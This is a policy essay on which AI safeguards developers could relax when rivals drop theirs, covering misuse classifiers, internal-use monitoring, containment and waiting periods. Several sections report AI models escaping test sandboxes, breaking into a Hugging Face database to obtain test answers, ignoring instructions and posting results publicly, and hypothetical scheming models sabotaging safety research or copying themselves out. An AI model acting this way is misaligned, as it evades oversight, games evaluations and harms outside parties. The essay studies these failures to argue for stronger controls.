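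Dropping a safeguard for everyone helps defenders who can quickly put a powerful model to use and exposes those who can't. Hugging Face has engineers who can do this within hours, but most hospitals don't.

A developer can avoid some of this by giving verified defenders more access while keeping its general safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding flaws and developing fixes, which the company offers to selected customers. If that works well, a developer loses less by keeping strict safeguards for the public and has less reason to drop them when a rival releases an unguarded model.

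Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the substitution argument much further. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. That may be true over a year or two, but probably not over the next few months, because the test results still show tasks that only the best closed models do reliably.

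It is less certain how much harm those extra abilities would cause. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks*, had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview and that little had changed since its release, so an open release of Mythos would have sped up existing risks without creating a disaster. After a wave of serious software flaws became public in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

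If Lambert is right, both numbers in the invented example are too high for cyberattacks. The rival's model would add less than 1.8 points, and the careful developer would add less than the example assumes by following the rival.

Most cyberattacks also leave room for correction. Companies can repair software and restore data, and a developer that sees its model contributing to attacks can tighten its classifier again. Some harm is permanent, including the publication of private records and deaths when hospital systems fail. But a developer that relaxes a cyber safeguard too early will usually get some warning before the most serious harm occurs. Cyber safeguards therefore fit in the conditional layer, provided the developer compares models task by task and keeps its safeguards on tasks where its own model is still clearly ahead.

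### Biological weapons

The evidence on substitution is much thinner for biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its test shows that a less protected model exists, but not whether that model is capable enough to help anyone make a weapon.

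In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and close to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap is far smaller than in cyberattacks. But these are multiple-choice questions, and making a weapon also takes practical skills that they don't measure.

Attackers also differ between biology and cybersecurity. Few people want to release a pathogen, and fewer could do so without help. A criminal gang that attacks networks every week will soon learn which model is least protected, while a lone amateur might make one serious attempt at a biological attack, which a refusal could end. The share of attackers who don't switch models may therefore be higher in biology, and in the invented example that share alone can be enough to rule out relaxing the safeguards. This is uncertain, because a determined amateur also has plenty of time to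 look for a less protected model.

The main difference is what happens if the developer is wrong. Suppose it's 90% sure that its model is no better than the rival's. If so, dropping its safeguards would add 0.1 points. If its model is instead clearly more capable, which it gives a 10% chance, dropping them would add 1.5. The expected increase is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24 points, which is under the limit of 0.5, so the clause would allow the change for both cyber and biological safeguards.

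A pathogen released once can cause a worldwide pandemic, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no higher tier for the worst disasters, so a test based only on the chance of severe harm would treat a cyberattack that caused $300 billion in damage the same as a pandemic that killed millions.

A developer could correct for this by setting a lower limit for biology. If the limit were 0.05 points, the clause would forbid relaxing safeguards even when the two models were equally good. The developer's biological safeguards would be fixed in practice, even if it didn't name them as exempt.

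If a public model really does give amateurs everything they need, a classifier will stop very few of them, however terrible the harm. But a developer would need to be much surer of this before dropping a safeguard against biological weapons than one against cyberattacks. A narrow safeguard also interferes less with legitimate work in biology than in cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues note that biologists use language models widely for reviewing literature, writing and coding. A classifier that blocks only help with weapons should affect almost none of that work, although a crude one could obstruct vaccine research.

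The case for including safeguards in the fixed core is therefore stronger for biological misuse than for cyber misuse. Anthropic's unconditional promise is broadly consistent with this difference, since it already covers chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

The promise could include an exception if a public model gives amateurs equally good help. To use the exception, however, the developer would have to test that model thoroughly and justify its decision in public, which would show would-be attackers exactly which model to download. A promise without the exception avoids that problem, but the developer might keep a classifier that no longer provides much protection.

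## Whether internal-use controls still protect after a rival drops its own

A model can cause harm before the public can use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A rival's unguarded release doesn't make a developer's internal models any safer, even if it makes that developer's classifiers pointless.

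### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Employees often give an internal model much more access than a customer would. At OpenAI, that access can include the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to a summary of OpenAI's policies by the Chinese site ITHome. Researchers also test versions without the refusals that public models have. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could use such a model for a massive cyberattack.

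The model may also cause harm without anyone asking it to. It could copy itself to a server outside the company's control, or sabotage the research it helps with by altering numbers or hiding inconvenient results. Sabotage is hard to catch because researchers don't know in advance what the right result is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, warns that a company might unknowingly let a scheming system, one that hides its real aims, automate AI research or even replace safety researchers. Such a system could pass its flaws on to its successors.

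Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for most kinds of misalignment it considers, customers' use is less likely to lead to catastrophe than the company's own use.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of themselves

OpenAI lists several ways to show that the required safeguards against misalignment are sufficient for large-scale internal use of a model at the High cybersecurity level. It could show that the model reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch harmful actions in time, or that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model able to get past these limits could leave the company unable to track or reduce any of its other risks. Internal-use controls therefore support the other safeguards, much as weight security does.

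OpenAI's safeguards during development at the Critical level must work against both malicious people and the model itself.

The central logs of AI development described earlier are part of the "eyes on everything" goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic can change its Roadmap goals, but all full-time employees receive the unredacted version, so they could notice if the company weakened a goal that the public can't fully see.

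### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

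Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the emails.

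OpenAI's framework may not have required safeguards against misalignment in this case, because a test may not count as a "large-scale internal deployment". A fixed core that copied that wording could have the same gap. OpenAI's later monitoring rule closes that gap by covering training and testing.

Monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favors the system, because OpenAI expanded it after learning what had happened. A real incident in September is better evidence. A configuration error let a model in training reach the internet, and the system flagged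 it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so monitoring limited the damage but did not keep the model contained.

Frenkel and colleagues report that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic have also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some involved US government sites, though Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

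### Harms from separate systems add up

Internal-use controls still protect after a rival drops its own, because each company's escaped models can do separate damage. Hugging Face, for example, would have been no safer if another company's models had also been running unmonitored. Misuse is different because an attacker can use a rival's unguarded model instead of a careful developer's.

Suppose internal-use controls reduce the yearly chance that a developer's own systems cause a catastrophe from 3% to 0.5%, and that the two developers' risks are independent. These figures are invented. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe.

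| The rival | Developer keeps its controls | Developer drops them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its controls | 1.00% | 3.49% | 2.49 points |
| Has dropped its controls | 3.49% | 5.91% | 2.43 points |

A rival's decision to drop its internal-use controls barely changes how much the developer's own controls protect. In the earlier misuse example, by contrast, the careful developer's safeguards prevented only 0.1 points of risk when a rival had an equally capable model without safeguards.

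The increase equals 2.5 points multiplied by the chance that the rival avoids a catastrophe. If the rival had a 90% chance of causing one, the developer's controls would prevent an increase of only 0.25 points. So a developer could dismiss its controls on these grounds only if it thought a catastrophe elsewhere was almost certain. This discount doesn't apply to smaller harms, such as break-ins, because a second break-in does further damage.

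The risks may not be fully independent, since developers train their models in similar ways and the models may fail alike. If two systems tend to fail in the same years, the second adds less to the chance of at least one catastrophe than an independent risk would. But two failures at once could be harder to contain.

OpenAI's clause would forbid dropping these controls if the company applied its condition on overall risk honestly, since an increase of more than two points is clearly meaningful. The July breach weakens the case for relying on the clause instead of naming these controls as exempt, because OpenAI left a model unmonitored after misjudging how dangerous it was, and the clause depends on the same kind of judgement. A rule to monitor every new model until tests have shown what it can do would protect against this mistake.

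### Why these controls may cost the most

The main argument against keeping internal-use controls fixed is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used for internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months. Limits on internal use can therefore slow a developer's next model as well as its current work, while a rival without them gets better research tools sooner.

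Keeping the controls could increase the total risk if the rival is careless. Suppose the developer keeps them and falls behind, and the rival's more advanced systems raise the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 3% to 6%. The combined risk is then 6.47%, compared with 5.91% if the developer had dropped its controls and kept pace. This argument works only if the controls slow the developer enough to double the rival's risk. Monitoring seems unlikely to do that, even if it takes about a fifth more computing power, but a long ban on using new models for research more plausibly could.

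Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer keeps its promises about internal use. California requires the largest developers to report on these risks, but the reports go privately to a state office and don't have to meet any minimum standard. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose that an internal model had ignored instructions and posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

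This secrecy makes a fixed promise less reassuring, but it is at least as big a problem for a conditional promise. A developer could rarely confirm that a rival had relaxed its internal controls unless the rival admitted it or had a public accident.

Outside assessors could help. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four, including Apollo Research. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's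 promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### OpenAI's controls by stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to public release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, code and infrastructure | Alignment, limits built into the system and live monitoring |
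| External deployment | Users' own tools and data | Alignment and limits built into the system |

OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, which tests the containment against the abilities of the models it has to contain.

After a serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A central control can then stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, ITHome reports.

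Moving a model from research to internal deployment is delicate because the model gains access while OpenAI comes to depend more on its good behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Internal use can therefore expose a model's faults before the public encounters them, but only if the company is watching for them.

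### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one until people can no longer keep up. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

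The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days loses *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress at the new speed. The table assumes that researchers would otherwise have used the new model from the first day.

| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
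|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

A developer that waited 90 days alone before using a new frontier model internally could lose half of a three-month lead if that model doubled its research speed. The loss would recur with every new frontier model. A two-week wait would be much easier to bear alone.

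Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as research that increases capability. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and the boundary is unclear. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable.

The exemption also lets Anthropic use the new model internally from the first day. The 14-day wait therefore does little to prevent an escape like the one in July, and it doesn't stop a scheming model from sabotaging the safety research it is allowed to do. Anthropic would still need monitoring and containment during the wait.

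### What to fix and what to leave adjustable

Monitoring and containment should stay fixed because they reduce the danger from a developer's own systems whatever its rivals do. The commitment should cover training and testing as well as everyday internal use. It should also specify required results, such as how quickly staff must learn of an escape and be able to stop the model, rather than techniques. The September incident gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

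The length of the wait is a better candidate for the conditional layer. Part of its value is the time it gives a developer to study a new model before relying on it, which is just as useful when a rival moves faster. The rest comes from slowing the whole field, which one company can't do if its competitors carry on. A developer could therefore fix a short minimum and wait longer only if its rivals did the same. Amodei's combination of a 14-day wait adopted alone and a 60- to 90-day wait required by law would work similarly, although a law would bind competitors rather than depend on their choices.

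The minimum could also last until the developer had finished a set of tests. That would suit a model that was unusually hard to understand, but the developer could declare the tests finished early. An assessor with access to usage records could more easily check whether a fixed number of days had passed.

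## Which safeguards could be relaxed and what that regains

Waiting 90 days to use a new model burdens a developer far more than waiting 14 days, and the burdens of other safeguards differ at least as much. Relaxing a light one gains the developer almost nothing. Companies have published only a few figures on these burdens, and the figures measure different things.

### What the published figures measure

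OpenAI's monitoring is an example of a safeguard that uses a lot of computing power. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to larger automated systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The 20% overhead is a share of the computing power that the monitored activity uses, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between kinds of training and testing. OpenAI doesn't monitor everything its computers do in this way, so Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. If the monitored activity took up 40% of the company's computing power (an invented share), monitoring would add 8% to the total. For Astra, OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers whenever the model uses tools, at a "significant compute cost".

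The drawbacks of Anthropic's classifiers are better documented, though mostly by Anthropic's own researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the first generation as a guard against questions about chemical weapons, and estimates that it added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. An earlier prototype, built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of traffic. The same kind of safeguard can therefore go almost unnoticed or make a product unusable, depending on how the developer trains it and where it sets the threshold for blocking.

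*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. A probe, a very simple detector, reads internal activity that the model produces anyway, so screening every conversation adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The paper's 3.5% overhead figure is a percentage of the old system's overhead, so if that was 23.7%, the new overhead is about 0.8% of the compute used to run the model. That fits the figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The percentage would presumably be higher on a smaller model, because the separate classifier would use the same compute while the model used less.

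In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the two rates come from different tests. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The new system does use much less computing power, but it probably reduces refusals by less than Anthropic's summary suggests.

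The effect of a delay is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about 15% of the lead over a Chinese company nine months behind.

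A commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its newest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back less than six weeks. Outsiders can't easily find out whether this is true.

The delay also has drawbacks beyond lost time. Mathur reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

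A company may lose less of its lead by delaying a finished model's release than by delaying its development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American companies. They train on the outputs of released models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might barely change, though the American companies would lose sales. The argument is weaker for a rival that is already level, since it probably learns less from other companies' releases.

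### Four tests for a relaxable safeguard

A developer could relax a safeguard only if doing so would regain a meaningful amount of time, computing power or customers. The change should also cause little additional harm to people outside the company, be quick to reverse, and leave the developer able to detect harm while the safeguard is relaxed.

A safeguard should pass all four tests before it is relaxed, because reversing a change quickly is useless if nobody notices the harm. If relaxing a safeguard adds harm at a rate of *h* a week, and the developer needs *d* weeks to notice and *r* weeks to restore the safeguard, the total added harm is about *h* × (*d* + *r*). If monitoring reveals the problem after one week and the developer can restore the safeguard in a day, the total is little more than one week's harm. Without monitoring, the problem might go unnoticed for 20 weeks and do about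 20 times as much harm. The formula doesn't work for catastrophes, where the first incident may do all the harm, so the developer has to rely on the change adding very little risk.

An efficiency gain in Astra is an example of a saving that fails because it weakens detection. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which uses less computing power per prompt but leaves part of the model's reasoning in a form other than ordinary language. Companies read models' reasoning to catch AI agents taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that adopted such a technique to catch up might regain a lot, but would see less of what its model was doing and probably couldn't undo the change without training another model. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses how major technical advances affect safety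 and monitoring before using them in training.

### Six candidates

Classifiers block some harmless requests because developers set them to block borderline ones too. A developer can change the settings to block only clear cases, and can undo the change the same day. If the developer keeps recording the conversations that are no longer blocked, it can still detect misuse. The change would regain almost nothing on ordinary traffic, since the newest classifiers block so little of it. Security researchers, whose routine work can look like an attack, might benefit much more. For biological weapons, the added harm rules out the change, because a mistake may be permanent.

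Widening trusted access for verified customers probably offers more, because it removes refusals for the customers who encounter them most. The developer can suspend an account immediately, but it can't take back a working attack the customer already has. It would have to keep monitoring exempt customers, and the added harm would depend on how well it verified their identities.

In a staged rollout, a developer offers a new model to a small group before releasing it to everyone. Shortening the stages brings sales forward, but if ChinaTalk is right, it also lets trailing competitors learn from the model sooner. The early stages also help the developer detect problems by watching how a limited number of people use the model, so it could shorten them only to a set minimum.

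Cutting testing beyond the required minimum risks missing flaws that take a long time to find. When Cunningham and colleagues had outsiders attack an intermediate version of their classifiers, the testers found only one jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions, and finding it took 100 hours. For a later version, testers in the reward programme found no jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that had stopped testing earlier might have released either version without knowing about its flaws.

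Running external review during a release instead of before it saves time, but reviewers lose the chance to stop a harmful release. If a review takes four weeks and would otherwise start when the model is finished, the developer regains four weeks. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, make this tradeoff less severe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that, under Amodei's proposal, they would assess training processes as well as finished models. They would therefore finish much of their work before a model was ready, and the developer would gain less by postponing the rest.

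A developer could also postpone targets that go beyond what the law or its own commitments require, such as stronger weight security than it has promised. This wouldn't reduce its present protection and might save a great deal. But if the developer later changes its mind, security that takes a year to build will still take a year, and its models will become more valuable to thieves in the meantime. Delaying the target by a fixed period would be safer than abandoning it.

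In the table, (J) marks the judgement it follows. The other entries rest on a published measurement or on how the safeguard works.

| Candidate | Regains real ground? | Adds little outside harm? | Quick to reverse? | Keeps detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margins on borderline requests | Very little on ordinary traffic; more in security work (J) | Yes for cybersecurity (J); no for biology (J) | Yes | Yes, if the developer records what it lets through |
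| Breadth of trusted access | Yes (J) | Yes, if identity checks are good (J) | Access yes; help already given no | Yes, if monitoring continues |
| Length of staged rollout | Sales yes (J); technical lead doubtful (J) | Depends on the model (J) | Partly (J) | Less of it (J) |
| Depth of testing beyond the minimum | Days or weeks (J) | Uncertain (J) | No (J) | Less of it |
| Timing of external review | Weeks (J) | Yes for minor updates (J) | Partly (J) | Later (J) |
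| Targets above the legal or stated floor | Possibly a lot (J) | Yes at first; less as models improve (J) | No (J) | Yes, unless the target concerns monitoring |

Most of the entries are judgements, and a developer that knows its own costs could replace many of them with figures. Outside biology, refusal margins and trusted access come closest to passing every test. Testing less deeply is a poor choice, because it saves a little time but gives up a good chance of finding a flaw before attackers do.

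### Why reports belong in the core

Published risk reports don't block attacks, but they make harm easier to detect from outside. They take few resources to produce, so a developer would regain very little by dropping them. If it loosened its refusals and also stopped reporting, nobody else could tell whether it had stayed within the limits of its clause.

Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies or very alarming. But he doesn't know how a law could specify a report that a company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy. Amodei concedes part of the problem, saying of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball,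 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A fixed promise to publish reports should specify some of their contents. A developer could commit to listing every safeguard it has relaxed, with the date, the reason and any misuse it has since found. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, as Amodei explained in a statement supporting the law. Companies covered by the law cannot save the small amount of effort this takes by relaxing their own policies.

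Mowshowitz thinks embedded evaluators have been "expensive and annoying" for companies, which have trade secrets to protect. That's a reason to negotiate what evaluators may see and publish. Removing them would help companies catch up with competitors, but it would also remove a way to detect problems.

### When a safeguard gets cheaper

A safeguard can move from the conditional layer into the core when its cost falls, even if attackers and rivals behave exactly as before. Suppose a developer thinks its classifiers are worth up to 30% extra computing cost while every leading company blocks the same requests. A rival then releases an unguarded model that removes nine-tenths of that benefit, so the classifiers are worth only 3%. These values are invented, but the overheads are Anthropic's.

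| Classifiers | Overhead | Worth before the rival's release | Worth afterwards | Afterwards, the developer should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 | 23.7% | 30% | 3% | Consider dropping them |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1% | 30% | 3% | Keep them |

At an overhead of 23.7%, the developer has a strong reason to want an exception. At 1%, the saving would hardly justify the work of confirming what the rival had done and estimating the added risk, so the developer might as well promise to keep the classifiers. The new classifiers are also harder to break. Testers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older type. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation is therefore much easier to keep now.

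The same reasoning explains why an expensive safeguard can still belong in the core. OpenAI's monitoring costs far more than the new classifiers, but it prevents almost as much harm even when a rival is careless. It may also get cheaper because, like the classifiers, it starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity, although the larger systems that investigate an agent's actions may remain expensive.

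A safeguard can become a heavier burden again if attackers find new methods. If a developer removed safeguards from the core whenever they became burdensome, its promise to keep them would depend on that burden instead of on what rivals do, which is little better. A developer could guard against this by promising to keep a safeguard only after its burden has stayed low across several models.

### If the list is too short

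Critics of a fixed core could object that the remaining safeguards are too minor for relaxing them to help a developer catch up. Answering one more of every 2,000 requests would not close a gap of several months. The safeguards known to burden developers most are monitoring, isolated research systems and stronger weight security, and the case for keeping those is strong.

The objection is weaker for a developer that is losing customers. If it cuts a rollout from six weeks to three and saves two more weeks by overlapping the external review with other work, general customers get the model five weeks earlier. If a new model stays ahead of its competitors for only three months, five weeks is more than a third of that time. The developer's research wouldn't move any faster, though, so a developer that had fallen behind technically would still be behind.

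If the list is too short to restore competitiveness, a developer shouldn't present the clause as a way to do so. Under pressure, it would be tempted to stretch it to cover monitoring or weight security, where the savings are. It would do better to publish the short list, accept the remaining disadvantage, and try to reduce it by making safeguards cheaper or supporting rules that also bind its rivals. It may not want to regain all the lost speed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and on that view some of the delay is a benefit.

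With a short list, the developer may not even need a competitor-conditional clause. It can sensibly adjust refusal margins and trusted access whenever it has better evidence, whatever its rivals are doing. It could reserve the right to change them within published limits and avoid judging what rivals do. The main reason left for tying them to rivals' conduct would be to discourage rivals from dropping their own safeguards, but the threat of relaxing them weakens as the list gets shorter.

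## How a fixed core changes what the clause deters

A competitor-conditional clause discourages a rival from dropping its safeguards only if the rival would lose something when the developer relaxed its own. The rival might lose customers to a product that now refuses less, or part of its lead if the developer's research speeds up. A rival that cares about safety might also mind the added danger.

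OpenAI justifies its clause by the added baseline risk, and mentions a "race to the bottom on safety" only to explain why it would stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic hopes its commitments related to competitors will help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom, to the extent that other developers also prioritise safety and can show it. Neither company claims to be threatening anyone, and deterrence would be a useful side effect of either clause.

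OpenAI's conditions also limit how much a rival could lose. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard only when doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, a rival that cares about safety loses almost nothing. If OpenAI stays more protective than the rival, the rival keeps some of its advantage. The remaining threat to the rival is therefore mostly commercial.

The strength of that threat depends on why the rival dropped its safeguards. A rival that loosened its refusals to attract security researchers would lose some of them if the developer did the same. A rival that stopped monitoring its internal models to speed up its research wouldn't care much if the developer loosened its refusals. It would care if the developer also stopped monitoring, but monitoring is one of the safeguards with the strongest case for being in the core. So a fixed core weakens the threat more against a rival that wants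 faster research than against one that wants customers.

### The condition for keeping a rival careful

Economists study threats like this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every period, such as a quarter of a year. If the rival drops its safeguards, it gains *g* in the first period, before anyone reacts. The developer then permanently relaxes its own safeguards, and the rival loses *p* in every later period. Both *g* and *p* are measured against what the rival would earn if both developers kept their safeguards.

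The rival gives less weight to later losses than to an immediate gain. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on one unit of payoff in the next period. δ reflects both the rival's impatience and the chance that the contest will continue. A rival that sees a 50% chance in each period that somebody wins the race outright can't have a δ above 0.5.

Seen from the first period, the later losses are worth *p*δ + *p*δ² + *p*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *p*δ/(1 − δ). The rival keeps its safeguards if the gain is no larger than this:

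*g* ≤ *p*δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *g* − *g*δ ≤ *p*δ, and moving the terms with δ to one side gives:

δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *p*)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the least weight the rival must put on the future for the threat to work. A lower value means a stronger deterrent. With invented values of *g* = 4 and *p* = 6, it is 4/10, or 0.40. A rival with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep its safeguards, because dropping them would gain it 4 but lead to later losses worth 6. At 0.3, those losses would be worth only about 2.6, and the rival would drop its safeguards.

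If a fixed core removes a share *k* of the punishment, the rival loses only (1 − *k*)*p* in each later period, and the critical discount factor rises to *g*/(*g* + (1 − *k*)*p*).

| Share of the punishment the core removes | Rival's loss per period | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.40 |
| Half | 3 | 0.57 |
| Three-quarters | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.6 | 0.87 |

The share *k* measures the rival's loss, not the number of safeguards in the core. A core of nine safeguards out of ten could leave most of the punishment in place if the tenth determined where customers went. For a rival that wants faster research, relaxing the easiest safeguards to relax, such as refusal margins and trusted access, would probably leave *k* close to one.

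A fixed core weakens deterrence less than these figures suggest if the developer would apply its clause honestly. A rival that trusts OpenAI to respect its condition on overall risk already expects it to keep the safeguards that still work, so a promise to keep them does not weaken the threat. Only a rival that expects OpenAI to bend its own rule would be deterred more by a clause without a core.

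### A threat that would hurt the developer too

Suppose the developer threatens to drop its safeguards against biological misuse if a rival does, and the rival drops them anyway. Carrying out the threat would bring the developer lawsuits, resignations and a share of the blame for any attack, so it would be better off doing nothing. A rival that can work this out in advance will ignore the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling made this problem central to his 1960 work on conflict. Carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, so the other side needs some reason to believe they would do it.

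In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the two-company model mentioned earlier to show when a similar threat is believable. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies can agree to keep pace with safety research and to race forever if either of them breaks away.

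If the risk of disaster is below a certain level, racing forever is a believable response, and the threat of it sustains the slower pace exactly when each company would earn more if both paced than if both raced. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two tied companies would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and about 0.345 by racing. A leader that slowed down alone while its rival raced would earn 0.340. Neither would slow down unless it expected the other to do the same.

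If the risk is higher, the threat to race forever stops being believable, because a company facing a racing rival would gain by slowing down for a while to avoid the danger. In this most dangerous case the threat is also unnecessary, since both companies would keep pacing to avoid the disaster for their own sake.

That supports putting safeguards against the worst dangers in the core, though the model is about speed rather than particular safeguards. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins both companies. If someone started a pandemic with a chatbot's help, the developers might stay in business, and they would then have less reason to hold back than the model implies.

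Credibility can be added to the repeated game by multiplying the punishment by *q*, the probability that the rival gives to the developer carrying it out. The critical discount factor becomes:

*g*/(*g* + *q*(1 − *k*)*p*)

If the rival thinks there is only a 30% chance that the developer would drop every safeguard, including those against catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per period, and the critical discount factor is 4/5.8, or 0.69. If the developer instead fixes a core that halves the punishment, and the rival is 90% sure that it would relax the rest, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7. The critical discount factor then falls to 4/6.7, or 0.60, so the smaller threat deters the rival more.

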